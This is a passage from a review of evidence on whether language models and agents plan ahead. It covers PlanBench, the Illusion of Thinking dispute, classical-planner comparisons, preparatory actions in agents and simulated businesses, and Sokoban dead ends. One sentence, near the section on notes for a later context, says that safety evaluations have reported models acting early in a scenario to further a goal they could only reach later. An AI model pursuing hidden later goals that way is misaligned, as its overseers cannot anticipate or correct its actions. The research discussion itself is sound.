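The retrieval view and the learned-planning view lead to different predictions for models that write a plan. If language models only retrieve plans, training them to reason should help mainly on problems that resemble the training data. Scores should still fall sharply when the names change, the problems get larger, or no plan exists. If reinforcement learning teaches models to plan, most of the gains should survive these changes, since a validator accepts a valid plan whatever the names are. Kambhampati and colleagues now think that such training stores a checker's signal in the model's parameters. If so, the gains could also carry over, so a good result would be stronger evidence against their 2024 position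 than against their current one.

### OpenAI's o1 in September 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's first large reasoning models (LRMs), o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, within a week of their release. The test used the 600 PlanBench problems with three to five blocks and gave no solved example. The table shows how many problems each system solved, with the best conventional model and the classical planner Fast Downward for comparison.

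| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

No conventional model in the comparison reached 5% with misleading names, even when given a solved example. GPT-4 got only about 10% right when the prompt explained how to translate every term back into the vocabulary of blocks. o1-preview solved more than half of the puzzles without that explanation. But misleading names still reduced its score by 46%, and random names by 62%, on puzzles whose shortest solutions have at most 16 steps.

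o1-preview did much worse on larger puzzles. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, it solved 26, mostly those with solutions shorter than 28 steps. It also struggled to report that a problem was impossible. On 100 problems with a contradictory condition added to the goal, such as C on D and D on C, it correctly called 27 unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it correctly identified only 16% of impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable ones impossible.

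Valmeekam and colleagues described the change as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning text, so they could only guess how it worked, but they could see how many reasoning tokens it used. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1 used more tokens on problems with longer solutions. On ordinary Blocksworld, the token count didn't track how many states a search algorithm would have to examine, though it might have if o1 were searching the same way. This evidence is weak, because the early version of o1 seemed to have a cap on its reasoning.

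o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 111 seconds on problems with random names. The planner Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer and made no mistakes. The researchers suggested having a cheap language model translate each problem into PDDL for a planner to solve.

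### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, was more pessimistic. It used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time, including Blocksworld. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of counters. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

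"The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its conventional V3, on puzzles of increasing size. It also tested o3-mini. Each model answered 25 times at each size. On the easiest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, and beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt contained an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same sizes as before.

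*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the models could write only 64,000. In another user's replication, a model had written that it was stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong on unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

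In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion, with good reason. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and by Lawsen's estimate the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, whereas a model that stopped early to save space would leave its list unfinished. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

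The program test doesn't show that the models can plan either, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise that a model could write from memory. Lawsen's better point is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, so a solver who knows it doesn't need to search. A tall tower therefore tests whether a model can apply a rule hundreds of times without a mistake. The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt supports this reading, since giving the models the rule didn't help.

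Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. They also had two copies of the model take turns, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. Its moves were usually legal, but it went back and forth without reaching the goal. An agent that picked a plausible move each time without a plan would behave the same way.

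Their River Crossing results are more informative about planning. When they used only solvable problems, Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This counts against Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that models failed at River Crossing because the web contains few large examples, since there can hardly be many with 100 pairs. But a boat that holds four allows an easy routine, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. With four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, that routine can't be used, and the solver has to work out who should come back and when. Gemini used the most tokens and failed most often on these much smaller problems. For this model, difficulty depended more on having to compare different orders than on the number of steps.

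### Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's 360 tasks

In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models in five domains with Fast Downward, a program that planning experts use, and found the models' results strong but inconsistent. Corrêa and colleagues then built a harder test from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks per domain so that models could not have seen those tasks in training. The test includes problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

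Each model received the PDDL files for the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and an answer counted only if VAL accepted the plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects, a change that does not affect the planners.

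| System | Standard names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan by themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, and replacing the names with meaningless ones reduced its total by only 14. A system that matched problems by their wording should have lost far more, as GPT-4.1 did. The newer Gemini models also had smaller losses, as the learned-planning view predicts.

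The lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu doesn't mean much, because each model had only one attempt per task. In the Spanner domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 tasks with ordinary names and 41 with random ones. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 and 39. Random names probably don't help that much, so a model's score in a single domain seems to vary by several tasks through chance. The systems also used very different resources. Still, a language model roughly tying with a competition winner is a major change from GPT-3.5, which solved nothing.

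The totals hide large differences between domains.

| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 |
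| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples and images | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and was also well behind in Sokoban.

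### Recognising a disguised puzzle

The obfuscated tasks use random names but keep the structure of the original problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often worked out which domain it was dealing with. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid on which something pushes something else. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the first four, it could therefore have used what it had learned about the domain from the web.

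Gemini's score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 141 to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognised domains. The two groups differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence against the idea that Gemini could solve only what it recognised. Even in a domain it recognised, Gemini still needed a new sequence of actions for each new task.

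Obfuscating the tasks made them harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536.

The older obfuscated tests have become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, first published in 2025, reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without a planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a PDDL-based system, which solved every problem in three of the four sets. However, newer models may have trained on the published Mystery puzzles.

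### Long plans and their cost

Several of the models' valid plans in Corrêa and colleagues' test had more than 200 steps. The longest was GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for moving lift passengers in the Miconic domain. If LeCun's formula applied with an error rate of even 1% per step, the chance of completing that plan would be about one in 35 million. So either the error rate is far lower, or the model corrects errors in its reasoning before it writes the answer.

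A plan's length isn't a measure of its quality, though. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with plans of at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than LAMA's for the same task. A lift that fetches passengers one at a time needs at most four actions per passenger, so a very simple routine can produce a very long valid plan.

The planners also need much less hardware. They typically finish in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Someone with a correct PDDL description therefore has little reason to prefer a language model, unless planners handle the domain badly. The results are more interesting as evidence of what the models can do than as a reason to use them.

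### Do these tasks need lookahead?

A planner that knows only the rules of a domain has to search, but somebody who understands the domain can often write a routine that never looks ahead. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write such routines. For each domain, a model received the PDDL rules and two example problems, and wrote a Python program that takes the current state and chooses one of the possible actions. If the program chose an impossible action, the surrounding code replaced it with a random possible one.

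The tests covered ten domains, including all eight that Corrêa and colleagues used, with problems much larger than the examples. Within the same time and memory limits, the model's programs solved more problems overall than the classical planners. The programs did best on simpler problems. On complex ones, having the model write a scoring function for a search algorithm worked better. As with Nilsson's ranked lists of conditions, foresight was needed to write the program but not to run it.

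So a valid plan with hundreds of steps doesn't show that a model compared alternatives, and people who doubt that models plan could explain many of the successes as following a routine. They would have more trouble explaining where the routine came from, since in this experiment a model had to work it out from the rules. Chen, Zenn and colleagues also report, as a preliminary finding, that models sometimes did as well or better when the rules used symbols such as "p2" in place of words, which counts against the idea that they simply match familiar wording.

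### Shortest plans

Finding the shortest plan is a better test, because a routine that produces valid plans usually doesn't produce the shortest ones. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they think classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) disagree for one type of Blocksworld puzzle.

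In most of their puzzles, the goal is a single tower made of blocks that start in different towers, and the block that will form its base is already on the table. The shortest plan moves every block that covers a target to the table and then builds the new tower, so its length is

```
C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)
```

where depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*. With three targets that have 0, 2 and 3 blocks on top of them, five blocks have to move out of the way at two actions each, and two targets have to go onto the tower at two actions each, which makes 14.

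Given only the PDDL files and one solved example, Gemini 3 Pro found plans of this minimum length for puzzles with more than 100 target blocks. The researchers also rewrote the puzzles as abstract operations on a graph, with no towers or blocks. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently after 150. LAMA began to have trouble at about 25 targets, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the puzzles. But the researchers gave the planners only 60 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test, so the comparison with the formula is more reliable than the comparison with the planners.

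No two targets in these puzzles share a tower, so digging out each target in turn is always the shortest method, and the solver doesn't have to weigh one order against another. Bohnet and colleagues also tested puzzles with two targets in each tower. Gemini still solved about 58% of them, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, compared with 21% before, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The researchers conclude that it had learned the best strategy for the simple case and fell back on a less efficient one when the targets interfered with each other.

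Those percentages also cast doubt on the claim that Gemini's successful plans in the simple case were always the shortest. If it solved 58% of the puzzles and found a shortest plan for 21%, only about a third of its valid plans were optimal, unless the two figures count different sets of puzzles. The critics of planning expected agents to solve Blocksworld puzzles but struggle to do so in the fewest moves, and the result with two targets per tower matches that prediction.

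Bohnet and colleagues say that Gemini's reasoning text shows it simulating the moves one by one. They leave open whether an internal map of the towers also helps it find the right block.

### A corridor with one box

Reasoning models still fail at some of the easiest planning problems. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini et al., 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the player only has to walk to the box and keep pushing. GPT-5, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B and DeepSeek R1 all got steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

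Monti and colleagues read this as a basic limit on planning ahead, but the puzzle hardly involves planning, since there is only one sensible thing to do. The hard part is counting, because the models had to read the corridor's length from a row of text characters and give exactly the right number of moves to be scored correct. As the researchers point out, small counting errors compound, much like the errors in LeCun's formula.

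Another of their experiments supports the counting explanation. When the models described the puzzle in PDDL and called a planner to solve it, results improved only modestly. A planner always solves a correctly described corridor, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the description or from how the models used the tools.

GPT-5 can write a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift, yet lose track of its position in a corridor a few dozen squares long. The lift problem is written in PDDL, which gives every object and floor a name the model can refer to, while the squares in the corridor look alike. Scores on planning puzzles therefore depend a good deal on how the problem is written, so it is risky to infer a general planning horizon from any one of them.

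### From a written problem to a working environment

In all of these tests, the model receives a complete and correct description of the problem, and nothing changes while the model works. An agent usually has to discover the situation through its tools. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents acting step by step did much worse than systems that wrote out the whole plan for the same tasks.

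A model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably order the steps of the shop's migration correctly if someone gave it a PDDL file that included the checkout code and the month-end reports. A real database comes with no such file, so the agent would have to find out that the reports exist. Corrêa and colleagues list the ability to work from incomplete specifications as a strength of language models, but their 360 tasks don't test it.

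## Whether agents prepare now for later steps

A fixed routine can solve many planning puzzles, so a long valid plan is weak evidence that a model compared possible futures. Preparatory actions are better evidence, because they help only at a later step, and an agent that scores actions by their immediate results has no reason to take them. However, an agent can also prepare out of habit or because somebody told it to.

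### A test with three conditions

Suppose an agent copies the shop's price file before editing it. Three things have to be true to show that it made the copy for a later step.

| Condition | What it requires | In the price-list task |
|---|---|---|
| No present use | The action brings the goal no closer when the agent takes it | The copy changes no price and passes no test |
| Later use | The agent uses what it prepared | An edit corrupts the file, and the agent restores it from the copy |
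| Need removed | The action disappears when no later step calls for it | The agent makes no copy of a file that it can recover anyway |

The last condition needs two versions of the task that differ only in whether an edit can be undone. In the irreversible version, the file exists in only one place, and saving an edit overwrites it. In the reversible version, the file is under version control, which keeps every earlier version, so one command undoes any edit. If the agent copies the file in 90 of 100 irreversible runs and 85 of 100 reversible runs, the risk of losing the file explains only about five of the 90 copies. If it copies the file in only 10 of the reversible runs, the risk explains about 80.

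The experimenters also have to make some edits fail, because an agent has no reason to use its copy after a successful edit, even if it made the copy for a good reason. When an edit fails, the agent can either restore the copy or try to rebuild the file from whatever text remains in its context.

An agent could pass the test without imagining a failed edit before it makes the copy. As Sion points out, a system can store predictions about which situations tend to follow and use them to choose flexibly, without working through each possible future at that moment. Passing does show that the later need controls the action, which is more than most studies of agents show.

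### Other reasons to make a copy

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agent is following an instruction. If the operator's prompt includes an instruction to back up files before changing them, the agent will probably make a copy in both versions of the test, so the experimenters should run the test again without that instruction.

Habit is harder to rule out. Comparing the two versions identifies an agent that always makes a backup because programming guides recommend one. But the programmers who wrote the training text probably made copies mostly when they had no version control, and a model could learn that pattern without considering what might happen to the file. The experimenters therefore need to give the agent an unfamiliar reason to prepare. For example, they could add a note to the editing tool's documentation that saving the price list deletes expired discounts, which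 the agent needs for a report three steps later. Coding agents that write tests before a fix may also be acting out of habit.

The software around the model may also prepare for later steps, for example by saving snapshots automatically or reminding the model to record its progress. In *Anticipate & Act* (Arora, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts which household tasks a person will want next, and a classical planner then finds actions that complete the current and predicted tasks together. A robot fetching milk for coffee can bring the breakfast ingredients on the same trip. In a simulated home, this cut execution time by 31% compared with planning for one task at a time.

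The extra ingredients disappear when the planner isn't given the breakfast task, so the system as a whole meets the need-removed condition. But the language model only forecast the tasks, and the planner chose the actions. GPT-4 forecast tasks almost perfectly after seeing two days' routines and some worked examples, so being able to predict later tasks doesn't by itself make a model prepare for them.

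### Animals that save food and tools

Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, had the same problem with animals. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is preparing for winter, but young squirrels do this before their first winter, so they can't be remembering a hungry one.

Tools are a better test, because few animals have an instinct to save them. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) let bonobos and orangutans choose a tool while they couldn't reach the apparatus it worked on. The apes often carried a suitable tool out of the room, brought it back an hour or more later and used it to get food. This meets the conditions that the tool has no use when chosen but is used later, though an ape might also keep a tool because it associates the tool with food.

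In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby and colleagues (2007) varied what the birds would need the next morning. The birds learned that they got breakfast in one compartment and nothing in another. When they could store pine nuts in the evening, they put about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. But they might simply have been storing food wherever they had been hungry. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different breakfast, and the birds tended to store each food in the compartment where it would be missing.

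Rats at junctions pause and turn towards each option, but a pause doesn't show what the brain is computing. Neuroscientists have also looked for planning in brain activity. Sion describes recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, made while rats approached a difficult junction. The activity represented places ahead of the rat along one route and then sometimes along the other. The equivalent for a language model is to probe its activations for information about its future actions.

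### How many choices are left

The Horizon Task, an experiment on people, may be the best model for the condition in which agents have no later need to prepare for. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes the task, in which a person chooses between two gambling machines. The experimenters dictate the first few choices, then give the person either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine provides information, but that information is of no use to a person with only one free choice, because no choices remain afterward.

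Suppose the familiar machine always pays 50, and the other pays either 30 every time or 60 every time, with equal chances. With one choice left, the familiar machine is better, since the other pays 45 on average. With six choices left, staying with the familiar machine earns 300. Someone who tries the other machine once and then keeps the better one earns 360 or 280, which averages 320. People usually explore more when they have six choices left rather than one, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed that the number of remaining choices affects exploration in data from 1,392 participants.

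For an agent, the equivalent is a limit on tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, ran a ReAct agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web-research questions with limits of 10, 30 and 100 searches. It made 7.87, 13.77 and 14.24 searches on average. The agent may have adapted to its budget, but the limit alone could produce the same pattern. If an agent made 6 searches on half of the questions and 22 on the other half unless the limit stopped it, it would average 8 under a limit of 10 and 14 under a limit of 30 or 100.

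Liu and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain after each result. On 500 software repair problems, with a limit of 50 tool calls each, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 55.4% with the tracker and 36.8% without it. It used about 46 calls per problem either way, so the tracker changed how the agent used them. This pattern is consistent with the agent reserving enough calls to finish the repair.

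However, the tracker comes with a guideline. In the web-research version, the guideline is to send three to five queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, two or three while between 30% and 70% remains, and one when less remains. The software-repair prompt differs only in minor wording. Following the guideline therefore explains the adaptation at least as well as foresight does. Showing agents the count without the guideline would separate the two explanations.

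Training can also teach an agent to act differently as its turns run out. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on games in which the agent has up to 15 turns to gather information and submit answers. They prompted GPT-4o to write example games showing the behaviour they wanted, including gathering information early and answering later. The models trained on these examples, then went through reinforcement learning with a penalty for submitting two answers in a row. In one game, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.69, compared with 0.47 for a version trained without the examples.

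The scheduling helps, but the researchers taught the model to do it. Because every game had the same turn limit, a model could also learn roughly when to start answering without tracking how many turns remain. If it learned to base its timing on the turns remaining, it should start answering sooner when the limit drops to eight.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did vary the limit, and they told the models what it was. In their TreeSearch task, the agent explores a branching structure of 772 points, each with a hidden score, and its result is the highest score it finds. Some branches begin well and then barely improve, while others begin badly and end with the best scores. The early steps down a branch of the second kind are much like preparation, since they bring little immediate gain. The table shows scores as a share of the maximum.

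| Limit on queries | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Simple exploration program |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 48 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The program picks points at random, favoring those that follow a high-scoring point. GPT-5 benefited from a larger budget but remained far behind. JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the 48 queries among four runs of 12 and kept the best result, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made all the same queries, so a model that used its budget well should have gained nothing from the split. In one failed run, a much smaller model entered a branch and followed it all the way down, however poor it was. Restarting gives such an agent another chance to enter a good branch.

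On the other two tasks, the split barely changed GPT-5's scores. The test used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and later models may explore better. But the smaller GPT-5 models still trailed the program when they were allowed more reasoning, so limited reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

### Ordering stock before it runs out

Agents running simulated businesses have to prepare, because goods arrive days after they are ordered. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had each agent run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agent pays for stock when it orders, and the stock reaches a warehouse three days later. Customers can buy it only after the agent pays another 35 yuan to send someone to fill the machine.

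An order therefore has no immediate use, and any agent that sells the goods it ordered has used the order at a later step. The system prompt describes the delays and costs but doesn't prescribe a strategy, so instructions don't obviously explain the ordering either. The software does help by providing a daily report of the stock in each machine, the stock on its way and any upcoming holidays.

Four of the five models managed stock worse than a rule-based program. The models included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so weak models can't explain the result. Shi and colleagues found that the agents had trouble managing their stock commitments and turning feedback into better policies. A rule-based program, like the fixed rule in Bansal and colleagues' produce market, can order ahead without any lookahead, so ordering before stock runs out is little evidence of how an agent made that decision.

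AutoVend's scoring also prevents it from testing whether agents stop preparing once the later need is gone. An agent's final score is its cash plus its unexpired stock, valued at what the agent paid and including stock that hasn't arrived. Orders placed in the last three days can't reach a machine in time, but they don't lower the score. If leftover stock counted for nothing, an agent that ordered for the sake of later sales should stop ordering during those days.

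Staff fill machines only on working days, so an agent that plans ahead should stock up before a weekend. As another control, the experimenters could allow weekend visits, which should eliminate the extra Friday stock.

An older simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), shows how mixed the behaviour can be within one run. An agent ran a single vending machine, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most profitable run. When placing one order, the model noted that it had 46 cans of an energy drink left and was selling six or seven a day, rising to eight to ten at weekends. That was about a week's supply, and deliveries took a few days, so it was ordering in good time. But in the same run, when the machine ran low, the model often bought new products instead of restocking it with products it already had in storage. The score only partly reflected this mistake because it counted unsold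 stock at its purchase price.

In another run, the same model assumed its orders had arrived before they had, tried to stock the machine with them, and eventually tried to close the business. The researchers also couldn't check whether the agent ordered less as a known end approached, because the simulation had no fixed last day. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

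Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, had seven models each run a simulated supermarket for 180 days, and only a few lasted the whole period. The best model remained well behind a policy that had access to information hidden from the agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the agents' lack of a consistent long-term policy. This is evidence that the agents prepared badly, but it doesn't show why they ordered stock when they did.

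### Notes for a later context

An agent may also prepare for losing earlier context. When a run outgrows the context window, the software drops or shortens the early part, and the agent keeps only what it has saved elsewhere. If it writes a note for that moment, it is preparing for later steps.

In *Vending-Bench*, the model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens and had several places to store information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, covering sales, stock levels and whether the day had been good. It never retrieved any of these summaries, so they don't seem to meet the later-use condition. However, each one stayed visible until it dropped out of the window, so the model could have used it for a while without retrieving it. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped the model reason. If so, they were also useful at the time of writing,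 which makes them a less clear example of preparation.

Software can help an agent by taking notes for it. JafariRaviz and colleagues regularly replaced the history of a run with a summary that listed past queries, their results and unexplored areas, and included a question for the model about whether it was stuck. With six summaries, a small Qwen model's score on a search task rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the researchers decided when to summarise and what to include, so the model was not preparing for later steps.

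AutoVend's agents have a notebook that survives when the software shortens the conversation. Giving an agent a notebook encourages it to write in it, so a clean test would include the notebook in both versions. One prompt would say that the software will soon delete the conversation, and the other would say that the conversation will remain available. An agent that writes notes for its later self should write more when it expects the deletion, and consult the notes afterward. Even then, a note may not change what the agent does, as when Bansal and colleagues' buyers recorded forecasts and then ordered too little.

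Some safety evaluations have also reported models acting early in a scenario to further a goal they could reach only later, often one described in the prompt.

### Search depth in board games

In a board game, a preparatory move is one that helps only after the opponent has replied. To choose one by lookahead, a player has to consider at least three plies: the preparatory move, the reply and the follow-up (a ply is one player's move).

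The amount a model writes is a poor measure of whether it prepares for later steps, because a model can write hundreds of steps about the current position without considering the opponent's replies. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), about a traditional Vietnamese board game, measures planning depth as the number of steps a model generates per move, which sometimes exceeded 250 for Llama 3.3 70B.

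Chen and colleagues measured how far ahead models looked in four-in-a-row by extracting trees of moves and replies from their reasoning and averaging the trees' greatest depths for each model. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across models, so on a typical turn most models didn't look as far as their own follow-up move. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six plies ahead, and experts further. The comparison is rough because that research inferred depth from people's choices, whereas Chen and colleagues measured it from the models' written reasoning.

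Searching more helped the models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B built larger search trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. But the benefit seems to come from considering more first moves, because once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, search depth no longer predicted how often a model won.

They also estimated how much the deeper positions counted in each choice. For a position *s* in which the opponent moves next, they used the formula

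```
V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)
```

where *h* scores the board as it stands, and the minimum is the value after the opponent's best reply. When it is the model's turn, a maximum replaces the minimum. The number γ says how much the future counts, from 0 for a player who ignores it to 1 for one who relies on it entirely.

Suppose one move scores 5 at once, but the best reply brings the position down to −5. Another scores 3 and stays at 3 after the best reply. The formula values the first move at 5 − 10γ and the second at 3, so a player prefers the first whenever γ is below 0.2. The researchers chose the γ that best predicted each model's moves, and it was close to zero for every model they fitted.

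As Chen and colleagues had also found, deleting the deeper analysis from a model's reasoning barely changed its move. This resembles the need-removed condition, but it removes only what the model wrote about later moves and leaves the game itself unchanged. A stricter test would take a move whose only value is the follow-up it allows, add a piece that blocks the follow-up without changing the present threats, and check whether the model still plays the move.

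## Whether agents walk into dead ends of their own making

An agent that fails to prepare for a later step can often still finish the task, though less efficiently, whereas one in a dead end can't finish it, whatever it does next. If an agent can undo its mistakes, it can try something and correct course based on the result. Otherwise, it has to foresee the problem or have learned earlier to avoid it.

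LeCun's formula assumes that a system never recovers from a mistake, so it suits tasks with dead ends. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each of ten points finishes about 60% of the time.

Each view of agents therefore leads to a different prediction. A greedy agent should enter attractive dead ends as readily as it makes mistakes it could undo, because it doesn't consider what follows in either case. Critics of planning expect improvising agents to fail when nothing they can see shows an action's later consequences. If training teaches planning, agents should avoid the kinds of dead end that spoiled their training runs and do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

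### A push that the player can't take back

In Sokoban, the player can push a box but never pull it. In this small invented puzzle, P is the player, B the box, G the goal and # a wall:

```
######
#.P..#
#.B..#
##..G#
######
```

A greedy player that scores each move by the box's distance from the goal pushes the box down first, because no other first move reduces that distance. The box is now two squares from the goal instead of three, but it is in a corner, with walls below it and to its left. The puzzle has become unsolvable, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push the box up or right.

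The shortest solution is left, down, right, right, up, right, down. The player walks around the box, pushes it along the middle row and then pushes it down onto the goal. The first two moves don't bring the box any closer to the goal.

PostgreSQL returns an error when an agent tries to make a column required too early, but Sokoban gives no sign when a push makes the puzzle unsolvable, and the player can keep moving.

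Avoiding this corner takes very little foresight. The player could imagine the push and check whether the box would be stuck. It could also follow a fixed rule never to push a box into a corner that isn't a goal, much as Pengi reacts to arrangements on the screen. A trained model might have learned to give such pushes a low score. Puzzles in which several boxes block one another test foresight better, because the dead end may not match any simple pattern when the player makes the push that causes it.

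### How recent models do

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tested models on two sets of these harder puzzles. In the "Deadlock" set, the consequences of a bad push appear later. In the "Structural Fork" set, the player reaches a point where a reasonable-looking move can ruin the puzzle. The models had to solve each puzzle after seeing the board only at the start.

| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
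|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 74% | 44% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 42% | 23% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 19% | 17% |
| Structural Fork, 2 boxes | 84% | 60% |
| Structural Fork, 3 boxes | 34% | 20% |
| Structural Fork, 4 boxes | 7% | 12% |

Both models did much worse with more boxes, as one would expect if they couldn't foresee how boxes would block one another. But extra boxes also make solutions longer, and a model that avoids every dead end can still fail by miscounting its steps. Success rates alone don't show how many failures came from dead ends, or how early the models reached them. Newer models may do better.

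An experimenter could detect these dead ends directly by running a solver after every push and recording the first push that leaves no solution. The closest existing count comes from Wang and colleagues' knowledge graphs, where the single-step agent fell into first-step traps on more than half the questions.

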